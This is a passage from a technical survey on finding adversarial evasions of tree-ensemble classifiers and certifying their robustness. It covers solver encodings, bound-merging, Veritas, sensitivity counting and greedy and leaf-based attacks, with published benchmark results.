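The solver returns "optimal" when the lower bound equals the size of the smallest evasion found, and "infeasible" when no input satisfies all the constraints. If the program has a budget constraint, an infeasible result is a certificate that no evasion exists within the budget.

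A solver that runs out of time may still give a useful range for the size of the smallest evasion. Suppose it stops with an evasion of 12 changes and a lower bound of 8.3. The smallest evasion then takes between 9 and 12 changes, so the run has proved that no 8 changes to the input can evade the model. Reporting only the 12 would make the model look more robust than it may be. When Kantchelian and colleagues ran the solver on a hardened version of their boosted trees, it had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. They instead gave it the result of their fast attack as a starting point, stopped it after an hour and reported the best evasion found.

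If a run ends with neither an evasion nor a sufficient bound, the input's status is unknown. For example, if 700 of 1,000 inputs are certified, 200 are evaded and 100 are unresolved, robustness is between 70% and 80%.

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* speeds up the search by fixing the features that evasions rarely change and removing the branches that become unreachable. On two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of 10,000 evasions. Any evasion of the smaller ensemble also works on the full one. But an infeasible result for the smaller ensemble doesn't rule out an evasion that changes a fixed feature, so a complete version of the method then runs the full program. The approach gave an average speed-up of 7.7 times across the integer program and a faster search method.

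Rounding can cause errors too. Solvers accept constraints that are violated by a small tolerance, so a total score that has not quite crossed the threshold may count as an evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues also count a score of exactly zero as a change of class in either direction, although their classifier assigns zero to the class −1. A common remedy is to require the score to cross the threshold by a small margin. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of 10⁻⁷ and a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁹. If the margin is too large, the solver can miss real evasions and certify an unsafe input as safe.

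It is easy to catch a false evasion by running the altered input through the original ensemble, but a false certificate is harder to catch because there is no input to test. The encoding should therefore use the same number format as the model. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, uses 32-bit numbers, and rounding a threshold differently can send an input to another leaf.

Turning intervals back into feature values can also cause errors. Kantchelian and colleagues subtract a guard value of 10⁻⁴ to get just below a threshold, but if the next lower threshold is closer than that, the new value ends up in the wrong interval. Under L0 the size of a change doesn't matter, so the middle of the interval is a safer choice.

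### The 2016 comparison on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare tree ensembles with other models. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images from MNIST. They looked for the smallest evasion for each of 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% |
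| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers, taking the maximum of each | 0.20% |
| Logistic regression (two versions) | 1.5% |

An error of 0.25% is five images out of 1,990, so the differences between the first five models are negligible. All the errors are probably slightly too low because the models were tuned on the test images. The models differed much more in how easy they were to evade. The boosted trees and the random forest could be evaded with the smallest changes under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and under L1 and L2 those changes were negligible. Logistic regression made about six times as many ordinary errors as the tree ensembles but was harder to evade.

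An exact solver found the smallest evasions for the trees and the linear models, but Kantchelian and colleagues had only approximate attacks for the neural network and the support vector machine. Those attacks may have missed smaller evasions, so these two models could be less robust than they appeared. The trees' disadvantage against the linear models doesn't depend on approximate attacks. However, the comparison used only one pair of digits, so it provides little evidence about how trees compare on tabular data.

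### Logic solvers and constraint solvers

A satisfiability solver searches for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes every clause in a list true. MaxSAT has hard clauses, which must be true, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for being false. For the toy detector, the hard clauses describe the tree and require the input to reach the leaf with score 0.4 or the leaf with score 0.1. The soft clauses are "x1 is unchanged", "x2 is unchanged" and so on, each with a penalty of 1. The solver minimizes the total penalty, and the minimum is 2.

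The class constraint is the difficult part of encoding an ensemble. If every tree has one vote, the clauses only have to count votes. Fractional scores require many more clauses because the solver has to add them using true-or-false variables. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives a single MaxSAT encoding for forests with equal votes, forests with weighted votes and boosted trees. The paper uses it to explain predictions, but the constraints on trees and classes are the same as for finding an evasion.

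SMT solvers add arithmetic to satisfiability solving, so they can handle thresholds and scores directly. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used one to check models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide. One rule was that a model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. The solver searched for an input that broke this rule and found one for a boosted model with 82.5% accuracy. To find an evasion, the solver would instead search for an input that differs from a given one in at most k features and is classified differently.

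Pseudo-Boolean solvers fall in between, since they use true-or-false variables but allow weighted sums. Ahmad and colleagues used one to check whether changing particular features can ever alter an ensemble's prediction. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, found that an integer program based on the 2016 encoding was slower than the pseudo-Boolean solver on the same problem. With an improved encoding, the integer program was faster and could handle up to 800 trees of depth 8. Their problem is harder than evasion in one respect, because the solver has to choose both inputs of a pair instead of starting from a given one.

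Khouna and colleagues introduced a method based on constraint programming, in which a variable can take any value from a finite list. Each numerical feature has one variable that indicates which interval the feature's value lies in, so the order constraints on thresholds are unnecessary. The solver repeatedly removes values that can't be part of a solution.

### Running times and practical sizes

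Khouna and colleagues compared these approaches on ten tabular datasets. For the integer program, they used a later formulation by Parmentier and Vidal. Each search could use eight processor threads for up to 15 minutes. The table shows the median time in seconds per input when searching for the smallest L1 change, for forests of 100 trees of depth 5 with weighted votes. The times include building the program.

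| Dataset | Features | Constraint program | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students Performance | 43, none numerical | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | 5, none numerical | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Seeds | 7, all numerical | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Online News Popularity | 59, of which 37 numerical | 6.3 | 41.9 |
| Spambase | 57, all numerical | 11.6 | 61.9 |

The integer program took longer on Seeds than on Students Performance, even though Students Performance has six times as many features. This is probably because the features in Seeds are numerical, and numerical features have many more thresholds.

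Both methods proved their answers optimal for more than 99% of the inputs at this size, including on boosted trees. The constraint program was also faster under L0 and L2. Much of its advantage comes from being faster to build, and the two methods' solving times were very similar. The integer program therefore remains competitive for checking thousands of inputs against one model, because the user can build it once and change only the objective for each input.

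MaxSAT was the fastest method for forests in which every tree has one vote, but was inefficient with fractional scores. An SMT-based method came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons. According to its documentation (*Source code for ocean.maxsat._explainer*), ocean-py's public MaxSAT implementation has a default time limit of 60 seconds and provides no access to intermediate solutions, so there is no gap to report if a run stops early.

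Gerlach and colleagues ran the 2016 program with a free solver, SCIP, on a single processor core. They asked whether an evasion existed within a fixed L-infinity limit, and verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds depending on the dataset and the training method. Random forests generally took about ten times as long as boosted trees, although the models also differed in size. The time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Reducing a forest to a tenth of its trees made the search from 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

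If there are many inputs to check, it can be worth doing most of the work in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) divides the input space into boxes on which the ensemble's class is constant. It stores the boxes of each class in a search tree, in which every node has a larger box that encloses all the boxes below it. The distance from an input to the larger box is a lower bound on the distance to anything inside, so the search can skip whole groups of boxes and still find the nearest one. The proof covers L1, L2 and L-infinity, and therefore also L0 when all features are binary.

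For forests of 100 trees of depth 5, an integer program took 619 to 42,983 seconds to process 1,000 inputs, depending on the dataset. Using the stored boxes reduced this to 1.4 to 45 seconds, after up to about nine minutes of preparation. On the three hardest of the five datasets, the method also handled forests of 1,000 trees of depth 10. Preparation then took between 5 minutes and almost 2 hours, and the average search took 9 to 34 milliseconds, depending on the dataset.

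Preparation is the slowest step because the number of boxes can grow exponentially. A faster version stops after a million boxes and stores the unexplored regions separately. If the nearest known box of the target class is no farther away than the nearest unexplored region, that box is optimal. Otherwise, the error is at most the difference between the two distances. In the experiments, this version certified every answer and reduced the longest preparation from 6,633 seconds to 180.

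Exact search is therefore practical for ensembles of about 100 shallow trees on tabular data, and for much larger ones when the boxes remain manageable. The number of trees alone does not predict the difficulty well. The hardened model on which a solver ran for more than a day in 2016 had 1,000 trees, as did the ordinary boosted model, and was only two levels deeper.

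## Proving that no evasion fits the budget

A certificate only has to show that no input within the budget can bring the ensemble's score down to the threshold, which doesn't require finding the smallest evasion. A rough lower bound on the worst-case score can be enough. If the threshold is 0 and the true worst-case score is 5, a lower bound of 2 proves that no evasion fits the budget, just as the exact value would. A lower bound of −4 would not settle whether one does.

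The fastest bound to compute is the sum of the trees' separate worst cases, which takes one pass through each tree. Suppose four stumps test x1 to x4, and each gives +2 if its feature is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The input (1,1,1,1) scores 8, and one change can lower the score only to 5. The bound is −4, because adding the separate worst cases allows all four features to change.

### A graph of overlapping leaves

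To tighten the bound, a program has to check which leaves of different trees can occur together. Chen and colleagues represent this as a graph. Each vertex is a leaf that the attacker can reach, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the graph has one part per tree and no edges inside a part. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The cliques with one leaf from every tree are exactly the valid leaf tuples.

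One direction is immediate. If a single input reaches all the leaves in a tuple, it lies in all their boxes, so every pair of boxes overlaps.

For the other direction, suppose that every pair of boxes overlaps, and consider one feature. Each box allows an interval of values for it, above some lower end and up to some upper end. The box with the largest lower end overlaps the box with the smallest upper end, so the largest lower end is below the smallest upper end, and any value between them lies in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives an input that lies in all the boxes. Three circles, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without having a point in common.

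Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker's allowed inputs also form a box. Adding this box to the list shows that at least one allowed input reaches every leaf in the clique.

Chen and colleagues use the graph to bound the time for exact verification. With K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d features, it takes

min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }.

The first expression counts all the leaf tuples. The second comes from a known result on graphs of overlapping boxes, and counting grid cells shows why it is plausible. The Kn boxes have at most 2Kn interval ends for each feature, which divide the input space into roughly (2Kn)^d cells. Every valid tuple takes up at least one cell and no two share a cell, so there are at most roughly (2Kn)^d valid tuples.

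For the earlier example of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the second expression is about 41 million for two features and 10^38 for ten, and it exceeds the first once there are 40 features. It overestimates the number of cells, because these trees contain only 3,100 tests. If the tests are spread evenly over ten features, their thresholds give about 8 × 10^24 cells. Exact verification this way is therefore practical only for very few features or very few trees.

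### Merging trees in groups

Most ensembles have too many trees and features for this, so Chen and colleagues solve small groups of trees exactly and add up the results. Within a group, the program compares the leaves of two trees and turns each overlapping pair into a new leaf. The new leaf's box is the overlap of the two boxes, and its score is the sum of the two leaves' scores. If the group has a third tree, the program compares that tree's leaves with the new ones. One comparison per pair is enough because the overlap is itself a box.

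After this step, each group behaves like a single large tree. The program can take the lowest score in each group and add these up, or merge the groups again. For the four stumps with a budget of one change, the bounds are:

| Grouping | Lowest score in each group | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Four single stumps | −1 | −4 |
| Two pairs | 1 | 2 |
| One group of four | 5 | 5 |

A pair can score 4 with no changes or 1 with one change. The combination that scores −2 needs two changes, so the program discards it. Merging the trees into pairs is already enough to certify the input, although each pair still has its own copy of the budget.

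The bound is sound at every level because the leaves reached in the true worst case survive every merge, so each group's lowest score is at most what that group contributes to the worst case. The program can therefore stop at any level. Each merge raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the bound is exact once everything is merged into one group.

Merging 100 trees in groups of two requires seven levels. The early levels take little compute, but the number of merged leaves can grow quickly. Two trees of 32 leaves can produce up to 1,024 merged leaves, and four can produce about a million. Large-spread ensembles, which Calzavara and colleagues train so that each feature can affect only one tree, avoid this growth.

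Chen and colleagues also give a way to tighten the bound without another merge. Their program orders the groups and finds the lowest-scoring path that takes one leaf from each group, where consecutive leaves must overlap. Leaves further apart on the path may not overlap, so the result is a bound and not necessarily the exact value.

### What goes wrong with a budget of changes

Under an L0 budget, the graph no longer describes the attacker's options exactly. In the example, the leaf with x1 = 0 and the leaf with x2 = 0 are each one change away from (1,1,1,1), and their boxes overlap, so they form a clique. But every point in the overlap has x1 = x2 = 0, which takes two changes, so an attacker limited to one can't reach it.

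Wang and colleagues show the same failure for L1 and add a check. After computing the intersection of the boxes, the program measures the distance from the original input to that intersection and discards the combination if the distance exceeds the limit. The check takes one step per feature.

The program has to repeat this check at every merge, because leaves that pass it in pairs can still exceed the budget together. With a budget of two changes, the leaves with x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 pass in every pair, but all three together need three changes. Skipping the later checks wouldn't cause false certificates, since extra combinations can only lower the bound, but it would leave more inputs uncertified.

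If groups share features, a single change can lower the scores of several groups at once, so dividing the budget between them would produce false certificates. Dividing the budget causes the same error in a smoothed tree that tests one feature in two branches.

The budget also has little effect on small groups. Reaching a leaf never takes more changes than there are tests on its path, so with trees of depth 8 and a budget of 8, the program can't rule out any single leaf for needing too many changes. A pair of leaves can need up to 16 changes, so the budget starts to exclude combinations only after the first merge.

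For very small budgets, an alternative keeps the graph exact. The inputs that differ from the original only in a chosen set of k features form a box, and the method of Chen and colleagues works for any box, so it can be run once for each set of k features. For a 784-pixel image, a budget of one change requires 784 runs, and a budget of two requires 306,936. Chen and colleagues used boxes with one free pixel each to find pixels that can't alter a digit's classification on their own.

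Wang and colleagues tested their extended method under an L1 limit on ensembles of 20 trees. It gave the same verified error as the integer program on four of five datasets, and 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth. It was about 2 to 8 times as fast as the integer program.

### The results of 2019

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on ordinary boosted trees under L-infinity, with every feature scaled between 0 and 1. The table shows average distances. No evasion exists within the certified distance, and the integer program computed the exact distance to the nearest evasion. The attack used only the model's predicted classes.

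| Dataset | Trees | Certified | Exact | Found by attack | Time for the bound | Time for the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 4 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Covtype | 80 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 3.39 s | 355 s |
| Webspam | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.40 s | 47 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 5.14 s | 367 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.29 s | 68 min |

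On HIGGS, the bound was 79% of the exact distance and was about 3,000 times as fast to compute. On Webspam, the attack's average distance was about 35 times the exact one, so relying on the attack would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. The comparisons on Covtype, MNIST and HIGGS are less precise because the integer program was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs instead of 500.

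Relaxing the integer program to allow fractional values gave much weaker bounds. On HIGGS, the relaxed program took 50 minutes and certified a distance of only 0.00035. The path method raised the certified distance on HIGGS from 0.0022 to 0.0023, but increased the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

These times are from older hardware and solvers, and the integer program and competing methods have improved since. They were also measured for L-infinity, so they don't show how tight the bounds would be for an attacker who can change a few features by any amount.

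### Closing the gap from both sides

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) identifies three weaknesses of merging. Each step is large, so the program often runs out of time or memory after only a few steps. Much of the work goes into leaves that don't affect the bound. The program also produces no example of an evasion unless it finishes.

Their program, Veritas, builds leaf tuples one tree at a time and always extends the most promising one. In the version that looks for the lowest score, each incomplete tuple gets an estimate with two parts:

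- the total score of the leaves chosen so far;
- for each remaining tree, the lowest score of any leaf that is compatible with all the chosen leaves.

The remaining trees may not all reach their lowest scores together, so the estimate is never higher than the true score of any completion. The lowest estimate on the list is a lower bound on the worst case. If this bound is above the threshold, the input is certified and the search can stop.

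For the four stumps with one change, the first estimate is −4. Choosing the leaf with score −1 in the first stump uses up the budget, so the other stumps must all give 2, and the estimate is 5. Choosing the leaf with score 2 instead keeps the budget available and gives an estimate of −1. Extending this second tuple in the same way raises the lowest estimate to 2, which certifies the input. One more step raises it to 5, the exact answer.

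In this example, the program counts changes when deciding which leaves are compatible. It can reject any incomplete tuple that exceeds the budget, because adding leaves can only shrink the common box, which never brings the box closer to the original input.

A complete tuple gives a concrete input, and therefore an upper bound on the worst case. To find complete tuples early, Veritas first multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a weight ε below 1, then gradually increases ε. Devos and colleagues, who describe the search for the highest score, state that the best score is at most 1/ε times the score found this way. This bound can fail if some leaf scores are negative, as is usual in boosted trees. Suppose one stump gives −6 if x1 = 1 and 0 if x1 = 0, and another gives 8 if x1 = 1 and 0.5 if x1 = 0. With ε = 0.5, the search returns the input with x1 = 0, which scores 0.5. The bound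 is then 1, but the input with x1 = 1 scores 2. Adding a constant to all of a tree's leaf scores so that none is negative fixes the problem, and the bound from full-weight estimates is correct even without this change.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on boosted trees for handwritten digits, again under L-infinity. They computed 12,600 bounds, allowing ten seconds for each. Veritas always gave the tighter bound, and in 59% of cases it reached the other method's best bound more than 1,000 times as fast. It also proved that its final distance was optimal for 99% of the digits tested. The two methods ended with the same certified distance 84.5% of the time, so the practical gain in distance was smaller.

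Veritas can also compute the worst-case score for k flips. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees of depth 10 to predict a YouTube video's views from 330 binary features, each recording whether a word appears in the title or description. They then looked for the few extra words that would raise the prediction most. For a video described by "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude. Adding three words is unlikely to have such an effect on real viewers, so the increase mainly reflects how the model behaves.

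As of early 2026, Varshney and colleagues still describe Veritas as the state of the art for checking robustness around a given input. They also cite a 2024 extension to models with more than two classes. Chen and colleagues had handled such models by solving a separate verification problem for each rival class, comparing it with the correct class.

### Certifying all inputs at once

Each of these certificates applies to only one input, so a certificate for one malicious app does not cover another. A defender may instead want to know whether an attacker who controls certain features can ever change the prediction. An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features F if it assigns different classes to two inputs that differ only in F. If it is not sensitive to F, an attacker who can change only those features cannot evade it, whatever input they start from.

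In the toy detector, changing x2 and x4, even both at once, never changes the class. When x1 = 1, both possible scores are above 0.5, and when x1 = 0, x3 alone decides the class. The detector is sensitive to x1, because flipping it lowers the score of (1,1,0,0) from 0.9 to 0.1.

This definition counts even a tiny change across the threshold, so most useful features would fail the test. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a gap p, and count a change only if the model gives one input a probability of at least 0.5 + p of belonging to the positive class and the other at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, the prediction must move from at least 65% to at most 35%.

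Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3, and Varshney and colleagues extended the result to stumps. Their proof uses the subset sum problem. For example, we can test whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11 with four stumps. Three of them output 0 or 3, 0 or 5, and 0 or 8, each testing its own feature. The fourth tests a new feature z and outputs −11.5 or −10.5. If the chosen numbers add up to 11, changing z moves the total from −0.5 to 0.5, which changes the class. For any other sum, changing z leaves the class the same. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to z exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution.

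Sensitivity is easy to check for stumps if only a few features lie outside F. A program can try every combination of intervals for those few features and separately find the highest and lowest totals for the features in F.

Ahmad and colleagues solve the general problem with a pseudo-Boolean solver. Each threshold has one variable for each of the two inputs, and the variables for features outside F must match. Their program, SensPB, rounds the leaf scores to a grid in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find, so if the solver finds no pair, none exists. Rounding may have exaggerated the gap in any pair it does find. At the precision they used, each total could fall short of its target by about 0.1. For p = 0.15 the target is 0.62, so the two inputs still belong to different classes, but the probabilities could be about 63% and 37% instead of 65% and 35%.

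The table shows average times for checking one feature, with a limit of one hour:

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT solver | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 6 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two classes | 50 | 6 | 15 s | timeout | timeout |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 331 s | timeout | out of memory |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | timeout | timeout |

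Veritas's task was harder because it searched for the largest possible difference between the two scores, while SensPB only checked whether a fixed gap was possible. SensPB also timed out on some features of the IJCNN and HIGGS models, and it handles only two classes. Varshney and colleagues removed the two-class limit with their improved integer program.

A sensitive pair may not be relevant in practice. Varshney and colleagues show two images that a digit model classifies as 3 and 8, although both are meaningless blobs. Their program can instead search for pairs close to the training data, either by favouring common feature values or by excluding regions with little data. If it excludes regions, finding no pair proves only that none exists in the remaining regions, and an attacker may still be able to use an input from an excluded one.

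Some of the class changes that a verifier finds are correct. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran the verifier of Chen and colleagues on about 2,200 test inputs for IJCNN, and it reported 258 robustness violations. In 35 of these cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of class was to be expected. In 137 cases, the nearby examples all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few nearby examples to judge.

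Chandra and colleagues therefore look for a narrower kind of fault, in which a small, steady increase in one feature changes the prediction and then changes it back. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Deciding whether an ensemble contains such a fault is NP-complete for trees of depth 4. Their integer program still handled most of the models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, in about an hour and a half.

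### Counting the sensitive regions

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a model with one sensitive pair from one that is sensitive almost everywhere. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the sensitive regions of the input space. The thresholds divide each feature into intervals, and a region is one choice of interval for every feature. A region is sensitive if moving the selected features to nearby intervals can change the ensemble's score by more than a given amount.

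Their example has two trees and two features, each with two thresholds, which gives nine regions. Only the feature f0 may change. In one region the score is −15, and moving f0 across one threshold raises it to 70. No other move across one threshold changes the score by more than 80, so two of the nine regions are sensitive.

This definition limits the number of thresholds crossed, not the number of features changed. Moving one feature across three thresholds uses three units, while an L0 budget would count it as one change. A small limit can therefore miss attacks that change one feature by a large amount.

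Naik and colleagues split the count into smaller problems. Each problem fixes a pair of intervals for the features that may change, which removes many branches from the trees. Their program then represents the difference between the two scores as a decision diagram and counts the settings of the other features for which the difference is large enough.

A region can be sensitive for several pairs of intervals, so adding these counts would count some regions more than once. The program instead keeps a random sample of the distinct regions found so far. Whenever the sample gets too large, the program discards about half of it and halves the sampling probability. At the end, it estimates the total by dividing the sample size by that probability. If 5,000 regions remain at a probability of 1/1,024, the estimate is about 5.1 million. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of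 being within 10% of the true count.

The experiments covered 3,194 instances from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each program had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues' program, XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact general-purpose counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate general-purpose counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

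XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method, but still failed on just over half. It completed fewer than 50% of the instances with more than 400 thresholds, and some models had over 4,000. The instances were also relatively easy versions of the problem, in which only one feature could cross one threshold.

Some regions are much larger than others, so the number of regions is a poor guide to the share of inputs affected. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* measures the share directly. A solver finds pairs of ensemble boxes between which a permitted change alters the class, and the program adds up the affected volume. Boxes not yet examined may also be affected, so the result is a range. If the program has examined 60% of the input space and found that 5% of the whole space is affected, the true share is between 5% and 45%. The program examines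 the largest boxes first to narrow this range quickly. The tests used models of 50 trees of depth 3. The measure gives every possible input equal weight, so it can differ greatly from the share of real inputs that an attacker could exploit.

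## Faster attacks that read the trees

A certificate has to show that no altered input within the budget changes the prediction, but an attacker needs to find only one that does. Several attacks read the tests and leaf scores, as exact solvers do, but run faster because they don't guarantee finding the smallest evasion.

### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues designed a fast greedy attack for L0. It finds the single change that moves the score furthest in the attacker's favour, makes that change, and repeats until the class changes or the budget runs out.

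Finding the best single change is the slow part. A boosted model with 1,000 trees and four levels of tests has 15,000 tests, and each threshold gives the attacker another value to try. Running one altered input through the model takes 4,000 tests, so a single round of the search could take about 60 million tests.

Symbolic prediction avoids this by following all possible single-feature changes through a tree together. Like the walk with a running count for a single tree, it carries the constraints on the altered input down the tree, but with a budget of one, so it abandons a branch as soon as two different features would have to change. At each leaf that requires a change, it records the feature, the interval of values that leads there, and the difference between the leaf's score and the tree's current score.

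Stopping early lets the search skip most of a deep tree. If the tree has four levels of tests and no repeated features, an attacker can reach 5 of the 16 leaves by changing at most one feature. With eight levels, the attacker can reach only 9 of 256.

The program then has to combine the records, because one change affects every tree that tests the feature. Suppose that x1 is currently 5 and the attacker wants a low score. Three trees give these differences:

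| New value of x1 | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| From 2 to below 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| From 3 to below 4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| From 4 to below 8 (current) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or above | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The best new value is between 2 and 3, although the largest drop in any one tree comes from raising x1 to 8. A program can find the best value by sorting the endpoints of all the intervals and going through them from lowest to highest. It adds a tree's difference to a running total where an interval starts and subtracts it where the interval ends.

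If |f| is the number of tests in the whole ensemble and |T| the number of trees, a round of symbolic prediction takes O(|f| log |f|) time, while trying every value separately takes O(|f| |T| log(|f|/|T|)). The saving is roughly a factor of |T|, although Kantchelian and colleagues call it an exponential improvement. In the model with 1,000 trees, the program visits about 15,000 nodes and sorts 4,000 records, if no path repeats a feature. Symbolic prediction made the attack fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered images for training.

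### Features that matter only together

On the toy detector, as described earlier, greedy search flips x2 and then gets stuck at a score of 0.6, because no other single change lowers it further. What happens next depends on how the program handles this:

- A program that stops when no change helps reports a failure, even though flipping x1 and x3 would evade the detector.
- The published rule always makes another change, even a useless one, so x3 and x4 tie. If the program flips x3, it then flips x1 and reaches 0.4 after three changes. If it flips x4, it may end up changing all four features, or it may flip x4 back and forth forever.
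- Symbolic prediction records only changes that lead to a different leaf, so its records contain neither x3 nor x4. The best recorded option is to flip x1, which raises the score to 0.7. Flipping x3 then lowers it to 0.4, again after three changes.

The smallest evasion takes two changes. A final pass that tries to undo each change would find it here, because restoring x2 leaves the score at 0.4. Such a pass can't help if the search has stalled, or if it has reached an evasion that doesn't include all the changes in the smallest one.

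Greedy search scores each feature by the effect of changing it alone, and changing x3 has no effect until x1 has changed. Stumps have no such joint effects, so on them greedy search makes the same changes as the exact sorting method. In a tree with several levels, a large drop can require a combination of changes that are each useless or harmful alone. Greedy search usually has more useful changes to choose from in large ensembles, because many features have some effect on their own, but it still isn't exact.

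Zaro compared a similar search with an exact solver on the models that detect malicious network traffic. For each feature the attacker can alter, the search tries values on both sides of the thresholds within the L-infinity limit, using at most 24 thresholds. It keeps the value with the lowest score and goes through all the features three times. At the largest limit, which lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five, the random forest still detected 99.3% of the attacks altered by this search. The exact solver bounded the true figure between 98.8% and 99.3%. For the boosted trees, the search gave 99.2% and the solver gave 99.3% to 99.7%.

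The close agreement is limited evidence for one-feature search because the exact solver found only 55 evasions in all its runs, leaving few that the search could have missed.

### Climbing from the current leaf

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe an attack on a single tree that they believe was the first of its kind. It starts at the leaf that the input reaches, climbs to the test above it, and searches the other branch for a leaf of a different class. If there is none, it climbs another level and searches again. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the features that keep the input from reaching it.

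IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes this attack. The user can choose the class that the altered input should get and an offset that sets how far each new value goes past its threshold. The default offset is 0.001. A large offset may produce values outside the feature's normal range. If the path tests a feature more than once, a large offset may also push the value past another threshold and send the input to the wrong leaf.

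In the toy detector, the attack first checks the leaf with score 0.6, which is still malicious. It then climbs to the root and searches the x3 side, where two leaves are harmless. It makes two changes if it finds the leaf with score 0.4 first, and three if it finds the leaf with score 0.1 first.

The order of the search isn't the only problem, because a nearby leaf can take more changes to reach than a distant one. Suppose another tree classifies (1,1,1) as malicious and has these leaves:

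| Leaf | Values that lead to it | Levels to climb | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (current) | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | x1 = 0 | 2 | 1 |

The attack finds a harmless leaf after climbing one level and changes x2 and x3, although changing x1 alone would be enough. If ten tests replaced the one on x3 and the input failed all of them, the attack would make eleven changes, although one would still be enough.

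ART's own demonstration has the same flaw. The attack changes two features of the input (4,4,1,1), although lowering the first from 4 to just under 3 already changes the class. (Some of the tests printed for the other half of the tree don't match the result described, but this evasion doesn't depend on them.)

Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not explicitly minimize the change. On handwritten digits, its average L1 change was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on several other kinds of model. They had tuned the strength of those attacks to produce similar changes across those models, so the comparison doesn't show that trees are ten times as easy to evade.

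There is little reason to use this attack to measure a tree's robustness, because it may have to search the whole tree, and an exact walk finds the smallest evasion by visiting each node once.

### Moving one leaf at a time

In an ensemble, moving the input to a new leaf of one tree can also change its leaf in other trees. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, therefore search over valid leaf tuples, which are combinations of one leaf per tree that a single input can reach. Their attack starts from an input that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves towards the original input, so it has a working evasion at every step.

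The neighbours of a tuple are the valid tuples that differ from it in exactly one leaf. In each round, the program considers the neighbours that still give the wrong class and moves to the one closest to the original input. It stops when none of them is closer than the current tuple.

Switching one leaf can change several features at once. Suppose the search on the toy detector starts at the leaf with score 0.1, three flips from the original. The neighbouring leaf with score 0.4 is only two flips from the original, so the search moves there and stops, having found the smallest evasion. In a single tree, every other leaf is a neighbour, so the search always finds the best one.

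In each round, the program examines only the trees that keep a feature from moving closer to its original value. At the point of the current box closest to the original input, each feature that still differs from its original value lies at an edge of the box. That edge comes from the leaf of at least one tree, and the feature can't move closer unless that tree switches leaves. For each such tree, the program looks for other leaves that overlap the common box of the remaining trees, which is usually small and contains few thresholds. On a digit model with 400 relevant trees, each round had about 368 neighbours on average, and the search stopped after about 159 rounds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that examining the neighbours takes about as much work as one prediction.

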